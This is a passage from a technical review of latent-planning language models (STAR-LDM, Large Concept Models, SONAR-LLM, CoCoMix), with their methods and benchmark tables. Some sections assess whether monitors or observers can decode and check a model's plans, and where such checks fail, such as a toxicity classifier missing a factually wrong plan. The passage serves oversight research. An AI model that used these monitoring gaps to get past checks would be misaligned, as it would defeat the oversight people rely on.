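Lovelace and colleagues tested this on 1,000 neutral prompts for toxicity and another 1,000 for sentiment, with ten continuations per prompt. They compared STAR-LDM with DExperts, which fine-tunes extra language models to adjust the probability of each token. At similar fluency, STAR-LDM reduced toxicity more and controlled negative sentiment better. With $g = 2$, its positive-sentiment score exceeded 0.95 with little loss of fluency.

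### Stories, web text and quizzes

In the main test of coherence, STAR-LDM wrote 32-token continuations of 200 four-sentence stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared each continuation with one from another model, without being told which model wrote which. STAR-LDM won more than 70% of comparisons with GPT-2 XL on narrative coherence and commonsense reasoning, although GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 times as many parameters. STAR-LDM was also competitive with Pythia models of 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Its advantage in language quality was smaller, as expected if the plan affects content more than wording.

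A 32-token continuation is only a sentence or two, so the test measures whether the next event fits the story, not whether a long text is coherent. The judge's instructions also include three worked examples where one continuation is at least as good on every criterion, which may have biased the judge toward choosing the same winner on every criterion.

Each model also continued 5,000 web passages by 64 tokens. In the table below, MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, with 100 as the best score. The perplexity scores come from Llama-3.2-3B. Diversity is higher when a model reuses fewer phrases.

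| | Parameters | MAUVE | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 billion | 85.2 | 30.5 | 41.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 86.6 | 27.1 | 43.3 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 84.8 | 33.1 | 47.1 |
| STAR-LDM, $w = 1$ | 0.96 billion | 94.6 | 36.1 | 45.3 |
| STAR-LDM, $w = 2$ | 0.96 billion | 94.0 | 29.8 | 45.4 |

The large gain in MAUVE may not come only from the plan. STAR-LDM started as GPT-2 Large and then trained on about 16 billion more tokens of web text. No baseline is a GPT-2 Large given the same extra training without a plan. Such a model might also write more like a web page and keep to the story better, so neither this table nor the story test isolates the effect of planning.

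Multiple-choice tests show the plan's contribution more directly, because answers can be scored with and without it. STAR-LDM averaged 41.5% across eight tests when it used only the probability of each answer's words, below GPT-2 Large's 43.6%. It averaged 47.0% when it judged only whether each answer's embedding was a plausible plan for the question, and 47.6% when it combined the two scores, so the improvement comes from the plan score. However, Sentence-T5 embeds every candidate answer in these tests, so some of the knowledge may come from that encoder, which isn't counted in STAR-LDM's 0.96 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, STAR-LDM got 39.0% with the combined score, while GPT-2 Large got 42.9%.

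Fifty steps may be more than necessary, since perplexity improved little after 15 to 20. With that many steps, STAR-LDM took about as long as GPT-2 XL to write 96 tokens, even without the usual optimizations. The training passages were at most 128 tokens long, including the prompt. A model could in principle stop and plan again before each paragraph of the flood report, but the experiments use a single plan for one short continuation.

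### What an observer can learn from the plan

In both PLANNER and STAR-LDM, the plan is finished before the first word of the text is written, so it can be checked first. The classifier that steers STAR-LDM could also serve as a monitor, for instance by flagging a plan for toxic text. But it can detect only attributes that someone has labeled, so a toxicity classifier would miss a plan for the flood report that blamed the wrong contractor for the blocked culvert.

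Nobody can read the 768 numbers directly, and turning such vectors into words that people can trust is a separate problem. Wyatt and colleagues list opaque plans among the main weaknesses of this family, because a developer who gets a bad text can't easily tell whether the plan was wrong or the decoder departed from it. PLANNER partly avoids this problem because its decoder makes no random choices. The same plan always produces the same text, so anyone can run the decoder to see what a plan will become. But the output is the full text that the user receives, so it is no shorter or easier to check. STAR-LDM's decoder samples its words and can draw on the prompt, so even someone who could read its plan perfectly couldn't predict all of the content.

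## Large Concept Models: predicting the next sentence as a vector

PLANNER and STAR-LDM make one plan for one passage. In December 2024, researchers at Meta published a model that makes a new vector for every sentence, so it can keep going for as long as a document lasts. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, describe a network that never handles words. It reads a sequence of sentence embeddings and predicts the next one, and a separate decoder turns the prediction into text. The researchers call each vector a concept, so a concept here is a whole sentence. (Dynamic Large Concept Models, a later design with a similar name, use much shorter units.)

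Barrault and colleagues start their argument for the design with how people prepare a talk. A speaker outlines a flow of ideas, which stays the same even if the words change from one talk to the next. The researchers expected a model with separate levels for ideas and words to write more coherent long texts.

### From text to sentence vectors and back

Suppose the flood report has reached the end of its damage paragraph. The system writes the next sentence as follows:

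1. A program splits the report so far into sentences.
2. SONAR's encoder turns each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
3. The Large Concept Model (LCM), a transformer, reads the vectors in order and predicts the vector of the next sentence.
4. SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vector into words, perhaps "Volunteers brought thirty families out by boat."
5. The LCM adds the predicted vector to its input and returns to step 3. It stops when a prediction comes close to the vector for "End of text." or nearly repeats the previous vector.

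The encoder and decoder stay frozen while the LCM trains. *SONAR* (2023) introduced them as a way to compare and translate sentences in many languages. The encoder is a transformer that started out as part of a translation model. As *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (2025) explains, the encoder averages its outputs for all the tokens in a sentence to get a single vector. The decoder writes the sentence, or a translation of it, from that vector alone. During its own earlier training, SONAR also learned to restore damaged sentences and to give similar vectors to translations of the same sentence, such as its English and Burmese versions. The decoder can turn either version's vector into any of 200 languages.

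This bottleneck is as strict as PLANNER's. The decoder doesn't receive the earlier sentences, so its only information about the thirty families comes from the vector. An observer who reads English could decode the vectors of a Burmese report into English before the Burmese text exists. But decoding a vector produces the whole sentence, so the observer sees only one sentence ahead.

A vector of 1,024 numbers represents long sentences poorly. Barrault and colleagues encoded and decoded about 500,000 sentences and found that the decoded copies were especially poor for sentences over 250 characters. They therefore split anything longer than 200 characters at a likely boundary, so some of the "sentences" in the training data are fragments.

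### Why squared error averages sentences

The simplest version, Base-LCM, learns by lowering the squared error

$$L = \sum_{n} \big\|f(x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}) - x_n\big\|^2$$

where $x_n$ is the vector of sentence $n$ and $f$ is the network's prediction. The trouble is that a text can usually continue in several ways. After the damage paragraph, the next sentence might open the rescue, with vector $a$, or the cost, with vector $b$. If each happens half the time, a prediction $v$ has an average loss of

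$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|v-a\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|v-b\|^2$$

Always predicting $a$ gives a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}\|a-b\|^2$. Predicting the midpoint, $(a+b)/2$, gives $\tfrac{1}{4}\|a-b\|^2$, which is half as much and the lowest value possible. With more alternatives, the best prediction is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. A token model avoids this averaging because it can give "Volunteers" and "Repairs" separate probabilities, and the program then picks one.

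*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of decoding the midpoint between two sentence vectors. One sentence says that a restaurant's food is terrible and its service slow, and the other says that the food is excellent and the service prompt. The midpoint decodes to "The food in this restaurant is excellent and the service is slow," which is fluent but agrees with neither original. Because the two originals share a structure, their average probably makes more sense than an average of a rescue sentence and a cost sentence would.

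Barrault and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. On five-sentence stories, Base-LCM's predictions were closer to the real next vector than those of any other version. But when the researchers decoded its predictions and re-encoded the resulting sentences, the advantage disappeared. Its vectors probably lay between those of real sentences, and decoding and re-encoding moved them. The decoded sentences also had little to do with the story. Giving GPT-2 the earlier sentences raised the log-probability of Base-LCM's next sentence by only 0.06 per token, compared with 1.14 for the best diffusion version.

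### Diffusion and quantized versions

The diffusion LCMs sample one possible next sentence instead of averaging all the possibilities. They do this by removing noise from a vector over 40 steps, with the earlier sentences as context. In the One-Tower version, a single transformer reads the earlier vectors and the noisy one together. The Two-Tower version uses one transformer to process the earlier sentences and another to remove noise from the new vector using the first one's output. This split saves memory on long documents.

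Both versions use the same kind of guidance as STAR-LDM to strengthen the context's influence. Stronger guidance made the predicted sentence more relevant but also more likely to paraphrase an earlier one. At the usual setting, the Two-Tower model's predictions were about twice as similar to their closest earlier sentence as the real next sentences were.

The quantized LCMs replace the continuous vector with discrete codes from 64 codebooks of 8,192 entries each. The first code gives a rough approximation of the vector, the second approximates the remaining error, and so on:

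$$x \approx e^{(1)}_{k_1} + e^{(2)}_{k_2} + \dots + e^{(64)}_{k_{64}}$$

Each code carries 13 bits, so a sentence gets 832 bits. Even then, sentences decoded from the codes reached only about 70% of the BLEU score of those decoded from the original vectors. One version of the model predicts the number of each code in turn. The other predicts the target vector and then picks codes that bring their sum closer to it.

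The table compares the versions, which have about 1.6 billion parameters each, to a 1.4-billion-parameter token model trained on the same data. The distances come from the five-sentence stories. For the last two columns, the researchers fine-tuned each model to write stories on request. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference story, and the coherence scorer is a classifier trained on shuffled documents.

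| | Squared distance to the real next vector | Distance after decoding and re-encoding | ROUGE-L | Coherence (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM (squared error) | 0.177 | 0.237 | 23.7 | 0.482 |
| One-Tower diffusion | 0.236 | 0.236 | 33.4 | 0.968 |
| Two-Tower diffusion | 0.233 | 0.231 | 33.6 | 0.938 |
| Quantized, predicts vectors | 0.236 | 0.237 | 30.9 | 0.847 |
| Quantized, predicts code numbers | 0.240 | 0.246 | 28.0 | 0.704 |
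| Token model | – | – | 34.9 | 0.984 |

Changing the way the model predicts a vector doubled the coherence score, so Base-LCM failed because of its training objective, not because it used sentence vectors. Barrault and colleagues suggest that the quantized versions may have done worse because SONAR's vectors were not designed to be split into codes. But the ordinary token model, which has no explicit plan, scored highest on both overlap and coherence. The experiment shows that a model can write in sentence vectors with little loss of coherence, but gives no evidence of a gain.

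### Fragile sentences

A predicted vector is never exactly the vector of a real sentence, so a small error should leave the decoded meaning much the same. Barrault and colleagues call a text fragile if small errors change it a lot. They define the fragility of a text $w$ with vector $x$ as

$$\text{fragility}(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\epsilon}\Big[\text{score}\big(w,\; D(\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\epsilon)\big)\Big]$$

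where $D$ is the decoder, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to mix in, after rescaling the vector. The score compares the decoded text with the original, either by BLEU or by the similarity of their meanings according to a separate encoder.

They measured this for 50 million pieces of text at nine noise levels. Exact wording deteriorated faster than meaning, and long sentences were more fragile than short ones. The most fragile 5% were mostly web links, references, identification codes, numbers and text that mixes languages. Short technical phrases were also more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length.

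This is a problem for the flood report because if the vector for "Repairs will cost 800,000 dollars" is slightly off, the decoder may write a fluent sentence with a different sum. Barrault and colleagues warn that the facts in fragile sentences can easily go wrong.

Training the decoder on noisy vectors helped, as it did for PLANNER and STAR-LDM. On web text, the BLEU score for reconstructing clean vectors rose from 75.7 to 87.5, and performance fell more slowly as noise increased. Decoders trained with and without noise can write different sentences from the same imperfect vector, so anyone checking a prediction has to use the decoder that will write the final text.

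### The 7-billion-parameter model

Meta then trained a 7-billion-parameter Two-Tower model on 2.7 trillion tokens, or about 142 billion sentences, and fine-tuned it to follow instructions. The table compares its summaries of news articles from two datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, with those of other instruction-tuned models from 2024. All of these systems are now far behind the frontier, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing the design with ordinary models of its time. Fluency is a classifier's estimate of how often the sentences are acceptable English. Coverage is another classifier's estimate of how well the summary captures the main ideas.

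| | CNN/Daily Mail: ROUGE-L | Fluency | Coverage | XSum: ROUGE-L | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.1 | 0.963 | 0.560 | 18.2 | 0.769 | 0.446 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.1 | 0.972 | 0.676 | 21.2 | 0.922 | 0.621 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.0 | 0.973 | 0.692 | 20.4 | 0.941 | 0.658 |
| LCM | 36.5 | 0.767 | 0.459 | 23.7 | 0.683 | 0.284 |
| Human summaries | – | 0.850 | 0.586 | – | 0.987 | 0.418 |

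The LCM had the highest word overlap with the human summaries but the lowest fluency and coverage scores. Barrault and colleagues suggest that the classifiers favor text written by language models, since some models outscored the human summaries. That may explain part of the gap. But the LCM also scored well below the human summaries, which had the highest fluency score on XSum, so the classifiers probably detected real faults too.

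When summarizing documents of about 5,000 words to a twentieth of their length, the LCM scored 26.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human summaries. This was higher than Gemma and Mistral but lower than Llama, which scored 37.7. The LCM's summaries stayed closer to the source than Llama's but covered fewer of the main ideas.

The most demanding test for planning was the reverse task, in which the model expands a summary into an article. On CNN/Daily Mail, the LCM's fluency fell to 0.474, while the other models scored between 0.844 and 0.959. Barrault and colleagues report no coherence score for the 7B model on any of these tasks, although a main reason for building it was to make long texts more coherent.

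The multilingual results are stronger evidence for sentence vectors. The LCM itself was trained only on English, but it could summarize news in any language that SONAR supports. On English articles, the LCM scored 23.5 for ROUGE-L and Llama scored 20.7. Across the six test languages that both models officially support, including English, the LCM averaged 20.2 and Llama 19.7. Both models therefore averaged about 19.5 on the other five languages, which is notable because the LCM had no training on them. The LCM also scored above 20 in several languages with little training data, including Burmese, Hausa and Welsh, although differences in how ROUGE splits words make scores hard to compare between languages.

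### Plan vectors for whole paragraphs

A vector for the next sentence doesn't by itself determine the order of several sentences, such as whether the rescue comes before the cost. Barrault and colleagues therefore tried adding a higher level, in which the model predicts a plan for the next paragraph before writing it. They envisaged a separate planning model, but their experiment used a single LCM for both planning and writing.

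The researchers first needed training documents that contained plans. They used a program to divide documents into paragraphs of fewer than ten sentences, then prompted Llama-3.1-8B to describe the topic of each paragraph in one short, specific sentence. For a scene in which an old enemy challenges Superman, for example, "Superman" alone would be too vague. SONAR encoded each description as a plan vector, and the researchers added a special vector to mark each paragraph break. The whole set contained about 320 million paragraphs.

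With this training, the LCM would finish the flood report's damage paragraph, predict a break, and then predict a plan vector, which might decode to "Volunteers rescue families by boat and shelter them in a school." It would then predict the next paragraph's sentences one at a time, with the plan and all the earlier sentences available.

The baseline was a One-Tower LCM with the same number of parameters, trained on the same documents for the same number of steps but without break or plan vectors. Both models wrote stories, and Llama-3.1-8B rated the stories' coherence from 0 to 5 without access to the breaks and plans. The planning model averaged 2.82 and the baseline 2.74.

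The difference is statistically significant at the 99.9% level, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it is very small. The reported spreads of the scores, 0.62 and 0.70, are about eight times the difference between the averages. On the judge's scale, 2 describes a text that is hard to understand because the links between its ideas are unclear, and 3 describes a moderately coherent one. Both models therefore fell a little short of moderate coherence, even though One-Tower had scored 0.968 out of 1 on the earlier measure. The training data differed between the two experiments, but the contrast suggests that the shuffling test was too easy.

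The judge's ratings agreed only moderately with people's. On a set of texts that people had already rated, agreement was 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Barrault and colleagues switched to this judge because it did better than the earlier coherence scorer. The same Llama model had also written the topic descriptions, so it may have given higher scores to stories organized around the kind of topics it would describe.

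Even if the gain is real, it may not come from the plans. The planning model gets two extra vectors for each paragraph, which might help as pause tokens do. Marking where paragraphs end might also help, whatever the plan contains. A baseline could separate these effects from that of the plans' content by keeping the breaks but replacing every plan with the same uninformative vector, much as Wang and colleagues did with identical planning tokens. Barrault and colleagues also don't report how often a paragraph matched its plan, or how replacing the plan affected the text. The model can write sentences without using the plan because it still has access to everything it has written.

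For an observer, the plan vector has an advantage over the other vectors in this area because it comes before a whole paragraph and the existing decoder can turn it into a single sentence. PLANNER's decoder can only reproduce the full text. No one has tested how well the decoded sentence would describe the coming paragraph.

### SONAR-LLM: training through the decoder

Squared distance is a poor measure of whether two vectors produce the same text. A tiny error may change 800,000 dollars to 80,000, while a larger error may leave a simple sentence intact. Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, therefore judge each predicted vector by what the decoder makes of it. Their model predicts a vector $\hat e_t$ for sentence $t$, and training lowers

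$$L = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i} \log p_D\big(s_{t,i} \mid \hat e_t,\, s_{t,<i}\big)$$

where $s_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th token of the real sentence and $p_D$ is the probability that the frozen SONAR decoder gives it. The training signal passes back through the decoder to the model that predicted the vector, but changes only that model. Diffusion is no longer necessary, so the system makes one prediction for each sentence instead of 40 steps. The vector can also leave a choice open in principle, since the decoder can give some probability to "Volunteers" and some to "Repairs" and then commit to one.

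Dragunov and colleagues trained models of five sizes on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model continued 512 stories from their first two sentences, and GPT-4o scored the results. The last column shows how closely the third sentence alone matched the one in the original story. All scores are for the largest models, which are based on a 900-million-parameter design.

| | Grammar | Coherence | Plot | Creativity | ROUGE-L for the next sentence |
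|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 39.4 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 39.4 |
| Diffusion LCM | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 31.2 |
| Squared-error LCM | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.1 |

SONAR-LLM, which is trained with a token loss, scored roughly twice as high on coherence as the diffusion LCM but about two points below the token model. It matched the token model on the next sentence, so the gap may develop over a story, as the model continues from its own imperfect sentences. The diffusion LCM also did far worse here than in Meta's comparison, where it nearly equalled a token model. Meta's models were larger and trained on much more text, which may account for some of the difference. GPT-4o's scores also reflect much more than whether the sentences are in a plausible order.

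To see how the designs improve with size, Dragunov and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss of each one:

$$L(N) = aN^{-\alpha} + b$$

Here $N$ is the number of trainable parameters, $b$ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and a larger $\alpha$ means that the loss approaches $b$ faster. The exponents were 0.724 for the token model, 0.596 for SONAR-LLM, 0.525 for the squared-error LCM and 0.515 for the diffusion LCM. The curves fit well, but the models are trained with different losses, so the exponents don't show which model writes better. The curves also cover only models under a billion parameters on one very simple dataset. Within those limits, they give no evidence that sentence prediction would overtake token prediction at a larger size.

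The researchers also trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on more varied text. On XSum, SONAR-LLM had a ROUGE-L score of 18.5, the token model 20.2 and the diffusion LCM 12.0. On CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries tend to reuse the article's wording, the scores were 15.5, 19.3 and 10.1, in the same order.

Training the decoder along with the rest of the model lowered the loss by more than 10% but didn't clearly improve the summaries. But on a task that requires finding an exact number in a long text, it raised accuracy from 21.6% to 41%. Numbers were among the most fragile content in Meta's tests, and this result suggests that the frozen decoder is part of the problem.

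Predicting whole sentences should also save computation on long texts. Dragunov and colleagues calculate that a 600-million-parameter SONAR-LLM needs less computation than a token model once a text reaches about 4,096 tokens. But they assume an average of 60 tokens per sentence, and the sentences in Meta's 7B training data averaged about 19. Shorter sentences mean more predictions for the same text, so the saving would probably begin at a greater length.

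### Successors in 2026

Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026) extended the LCM to images and videos in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*. They trained an encoder to turn images and videos into vectors in SONAR's space, then fine-tuned the 2024 LCM to answer questions about them, using the same diffusion objective as before. The fine-tuned model beat two ordinary vision-language models in 61 of 62 languages. In the main comparison on individual tasks, it led on questions about videos but trailed the best models on document images and science questions. Most of these answers are short, so the results provide little evidence about coherence in long texts.

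The same work identifies a weakness in the original SONAR vectors, which crowd into a small region of the space. In a sample of video captions, they had a total variance of 0.049, compared with 1.83 for vectors from a newer encoder, OmniSONAR. Qiu and colleagues think this crowding made the original space harder to match with images. It might also contribute to fragility, since a small error can move a vector far relative to the distance between neighbours, but they didn't test that.

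*Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) describes OmniSONAR and Spectrum, a language model that Meta built on OmniSONAR. Spectrum reads a document as sentence vectors but writes its answer one token at a time. An encoder processes the vectors, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model uses the encoder's output as it writes. The researchers still used next-vector prediction to prepare the encoder, but the finished system doesn't predict a vector before each sentence, so it has no explicit sentence plan for an observer to decode.

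Spectrum keeps the main practical benefits of sentence vectors. Although trained only on English documents, it answered 61.9% of reading questions correctly across 122 language varieties, compared with 53.0% for the Llama model it was built from and 63.1% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The encoder and the layers connecting it to the Llama model add 6.5 billion parameters, but each vector replaces about 20 tokens. Janeiro and colleagues therefore estimate that Spectrum needs between a sixth and a half of the computation of similar token models on long documents with moderately long answers. In a separate test, a version of the model rebuilt documents averaging 6,725 characters from their vectors almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 99.7. This shows that sentence vectors can carry nearly all the details of a long text when they come from real sentences, whereas the LCM had the harder task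 of predicting vectors for sentences not yet written.

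## CoCoMix: predicting interpretable concepts alongside the next token

Large Concept Models predict sentence vectors instead of tokens, and their text was no more coherent than an ordinary model's. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) describes another design from Meta, called CoCoMix (Continuous Concept Mixing), that keeps next-token prediction. At every token, the model also predicts which of 32,768 features matter at that point in the text. A concept here is one of these features, such as "website address" or "phone".

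### From hidden states to concept labels

Tack and colleagues took the features from GPT-2, an older and smaller model with 124 million parameters, using a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had already trained on it. At each token, the autoencoder takes the hidden state from the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers and calculates a strength for every feature. It keeps the 32 strongest and sets the rest to zero, and its decoder can roughly rebuild the hidden state from those 32.

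A strong feature is not always useful for predicting the next token. Tack and colleagues therefore give each feature an attribution score, which estimates its effect on the probability of the token that really came next:

$$\mathbf{a}_t = \mathbf{c}^{\text{pre}}_t \odot \nabla_{\mathbf{c}_t}\Big[-\log f_{\text{con}}\big(x_{t+1} \mid D(\mathbf{c}_t),\, \mathbf{h}_{<t}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbf{c}^{\text{pre}}_t$ holds the feature strengths before the cut to 32, and $\mathbf{c}_t$ holds them after it. $D$ is the autoencoder's decoder, $f_{\text{con}}$ is the rest of GPT-2, $\mathbf{h}_{<t}$ is the earlier hidden states, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as a feature gets stronger. Multiplying it by the feature's strength approximates how much the feature's presence changes the loss. Because the formula uses the strengths from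 before the cut, a feature outside the top 32 can also score highly.

The four highest-scoring features become the training labels for that position. As written, the minus sign in the formula would give higher scores to features that make the real next token less likely. This is presumably unintended, so the example below reverses the sign.

### One position worked by hand

Suppose the flood report reads "The town opened its school as a" and the next token is "shelter". The features and numbers in this example are invented.

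| Feature | Strength | Change in the log-probability of "shelter" per unit of strength | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency housing | 3.0 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Role or purpose | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Flooding | 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Schools | 4.0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Local government | 3.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Sport | 1.0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The first four features become the labels. If the researchers had chosen by strength alone, "local government" would have replaced "role or purpose".

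The new model reads the same words but sees neither the labels nor "shelter". Partway through the network, a linear layer turns its hidden state into a list $\mathbf{z}_t$ of 32,768 scores, which correspond to a probability for each feature. Suppose the four labels get probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The concept loss is the average cross-entropy over the labels:

$$L_{\text{concept}} = -\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\ln 0.20 + \ln 0.10 + \ln 0.05 + \ln 0.02\right) \approx 2.70$$

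The four labels share one probability distribution, so this loss cannot fall below $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, which it reaches when each label has probability 0.25.

Next, the model keeps only the highest scores in $\mathbf{z}_t$ and compresses them into a single vector as long as a hidden state:

$$\hat{\mathbf{c}}_t = W\,\text{TopK}(\mathbf{z}_t) + \mathbf{b}$$

It inserts this vector straight after the token's own hidden state, so the remaining layers read the sequence $\mathbf{h}_1, \hat{\mathbf{c}}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_t, \hat{\mathbf{c}}_t$. Training lowers the joint loss

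$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big[-\log f\big(x_{t+1} \mid \mathbf{h}_{\le t},\, \hat{\mathbf{c}}_{\le t}\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{concept}}(\mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$, where $f$ is the part of the new model above the insertion. If it gives "shelter" a probability of 0.30, this position adds $1.20 + 0.1 \times 2.70 \approx 1.47$ to the loss. GPT-2 and its autoencoder only supply labels, so the finished model runs without them.

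### Fewer tokens but more computation

In the main experiment, Tack and colleagues trained models of 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. The largest CoCoMix model matched the perplexity of ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens, or about 43 billion. Its advantage grew during training. The researchers widened the ordinary models to match CoCoMix's active parameter count, so the models are close in size. However, that count leaves out most of the compression matrix $W$, because each position uses only a few of its columns.

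The inserted vectors double the number of positions that the later layers process. Tack and colleagues state that CoCoMix needs more computation than ordinary training but less than pause tokens. Papernotes' *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, a secondary source that summarizes the 2026 conference version, gives $3.37 \times 10^{18}$ operations for the smallest CoCoMix model on 20 billion tokens and $2.88 \times 10^{18}$ for the ordinary one, an increase of 17%.

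The increase in computation is probably much larger for the biggest model. The smallest model inserts concepts at the fourth of its eight layers, but the biggest, with 1.38 billion parameters, inserts them at the sixth of 24, so three-quarters of its layers need twice the computation. A rough count from the published layer sizes gives about 18% extra computation for the smallest model, close to the reported figure, and about 65% for the biggest. If that is right, the biggest model needed about 30% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same perplexity, despite using fewer tokens. CoCoMix would then help a developer short of text but not one short of computing power.

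### Comparison with distillation

CoCoMix uses an already trained GPT-2, so a fair baseline should use it too. Knowledge distillation does this by training the new model to predict the real next token and to match GPT-2's next-token probabilities. The table compares the methods after 20 billion training tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and accuracy is the average over five multiple-choice tests.

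| Parameters | Method | Web text perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Wikipedia perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69M | Ordinary | 25.3 | 107.6 | 52.3 | 42.7% |
| | Distillation | 25.2 | 99.3 | 51.0 | 42.8% |
| | CoCoMix | 24.7 | 99.1 | 50.9 | 42.9% |
| 386M | Ordinary | 16.3 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 46.8% |
| | Distillation | 16.4 | 24.6 | 29.1 | 47.0% |
| | CoCoMix | 15.9 | 19.3 | 29.1 | 47.5% |
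| 1.38B | Ordinary | 14.3 | 16.6 | 25.0 | 48.7% |
| | Distillation | 14.2 | 16.6 | 24.9 | 49.1% |
| | CoCoMix | 13.9 | 15.4 | 24.9 | 49.7% |

The two larger models can surpass GPT-2, and copying its predictions (distillation) then helps little or even does harm. Learning selected features from a weak teacher seems safer than copying its predictions. When Tack and colleagues trained on mathematical web pages, which GPT-2's training data did not focus on, distillation fell behind ordinary training partway through, while CoCoMix stayed ahead.

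The gains are uneven, though. At 386 million parameters, most of the improvement in perplexity came from LAMBADA. At 1.38 billion, CoCoMix gained one point of average accuracy over ordinary training. More than half of that gain came from WinoGrande, a two-choice test on which the ordinary model scored 50.0%, no better than guessing.

### Which parts matter

Tack and colleagues tested the design's components on the smallest model. Choosing labels by attribution instead of strength saved 17.5% of the training tokens. This is probably partly because attribution depends on the actual next token, while a feature's strength depends only on the text so far. Labels chosen by attribution therefore contain more information about the token the model has to predict.

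Predicting GPT-2's whole hidden state, rather than a few selected features, made perplexity worse. The concept loss alone gave a modest improvement and the inserted vectors alone gave little, but combining them worked best. Adding the concept vector to the token's hidden state also helped, though less than inserting it as a separate position.

The researchers also inserted pause tokens at the same layer to test whether the extra positions alone would help. Papernotes gives a perplexity of 25.1 for this version. Ordinary training reached 25.3 and CoCoMix 24.7, which suggests that the extra positions explain roughly a third of the gain and the concepts the rest.

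### Steering with a named feature

A user can change the predicted concepts while the model writes. Tack and colleagues multiplied the score of a chosen feature by numbers between −10 and 10 in the 386-million-parameter model. The model normally continued the prompt "The best platform for buying tickets is the" with a remark about a ticketing system. When they amplified the "website address" feature, it named Ticketmaster.com. Amplifying a "dollar" feature produced a ticket price of 25 dollars. Amplifying the "website address" feature in GPT-2 itself had the same effect, which suggests that the feature had kept its meaning in the new model.

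Other examples were less successful. Steering with a "year and month" feature produced broken sentences about fans and tickets. With the prompt "Latent concept modeling is a", amplifying the "phone" feature produced text about a relational database that didn't mention a phone. Tack and colleagues give only selected examples, so it isn't known how often steering works or how much it damages the text.

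### Whether CoCoMix plans

The predicted concepts meet part of the definition of an explicit plan. They are separate from the text, an engineer can find and change them, and the model produces them before the next token. But each set of labels describes what matters for one token. In the flood report, "emergency housing" might also suggest that the paragraph is about the rescue. One token earlier, when the next token is "a", the most useful features would probably be about grammar.

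The concept loss doesn't reward a feature for describing words beyond the next one. Some features may do so anyway, since a topic that helps predict "shelter" may also help predict "beds" later in the sentence. The model can also use earlier concept vectors at later positions, so they could carry information over a longer distance. Tack and colleagues didn't directly test whether the concepts predicted at the start of a sentence describe its end better than the preceding text does. They measured perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy, not the coherence of long texts. The evidence supports calling CoCoMix a partly readable step in next-token prediction, but not a planner of sentences or paragraphs.

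The predicted concepts also may not fully explain the next token. The ordinary hidden states continue through the network alongside them, so the model can use information that no predicted concept describes. Steerling-8B, a later model, was designed to prevent this by forcing its output through named concepts.

### Longer horizons and other kinds of concept

Other researchers have also changed the training target. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a summary of the text ahead. *Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026) and *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) still train the model to predict only the next word, but also reward it for words similar in meaning to the correct one. Another group of models predicts learned codes for short chunks of text.

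| Method | Extra training target | How far ahead | Predicted as a separate unit during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoMix | Four features from a sparse autoencoder | Next token | Yes |
| Future summary, bag of words | Which tokens will occur, in any order | Up to 12 or 100 tokens | No |
| Future summary, learned | Hidden state of a model that reads backwards | Rest of the text | No |
| Beyond Tokens | Synonyms or broader terms for a noun | Next word | No |
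| Conceptizer | Groups of interchangeable words | Next word | No |

### Summaries of the text ahead

Mahajan and colleagues add a small prediction network, or head, to an ordinary language model. In the bag-of-words version, it estimates which tokens will appear soon, without their order. For the learned version, the researchers first train a second language model on text in reverse. At position $t$, its hidden state $g(x_{\ge t+2})$ summarizes everything from the end of the text back to the token after next. The main model then learns from

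$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \big\|A(x_{\le t}) - g(x_{\ge t+2})\big\|^2$$

where $A$ is the extra head's prediction from the text so far. As with the simplest Large Concept Model, squared error favors an average of the possible continuations. That does less harm here because no decoder has to turn the prediction into a sentence.

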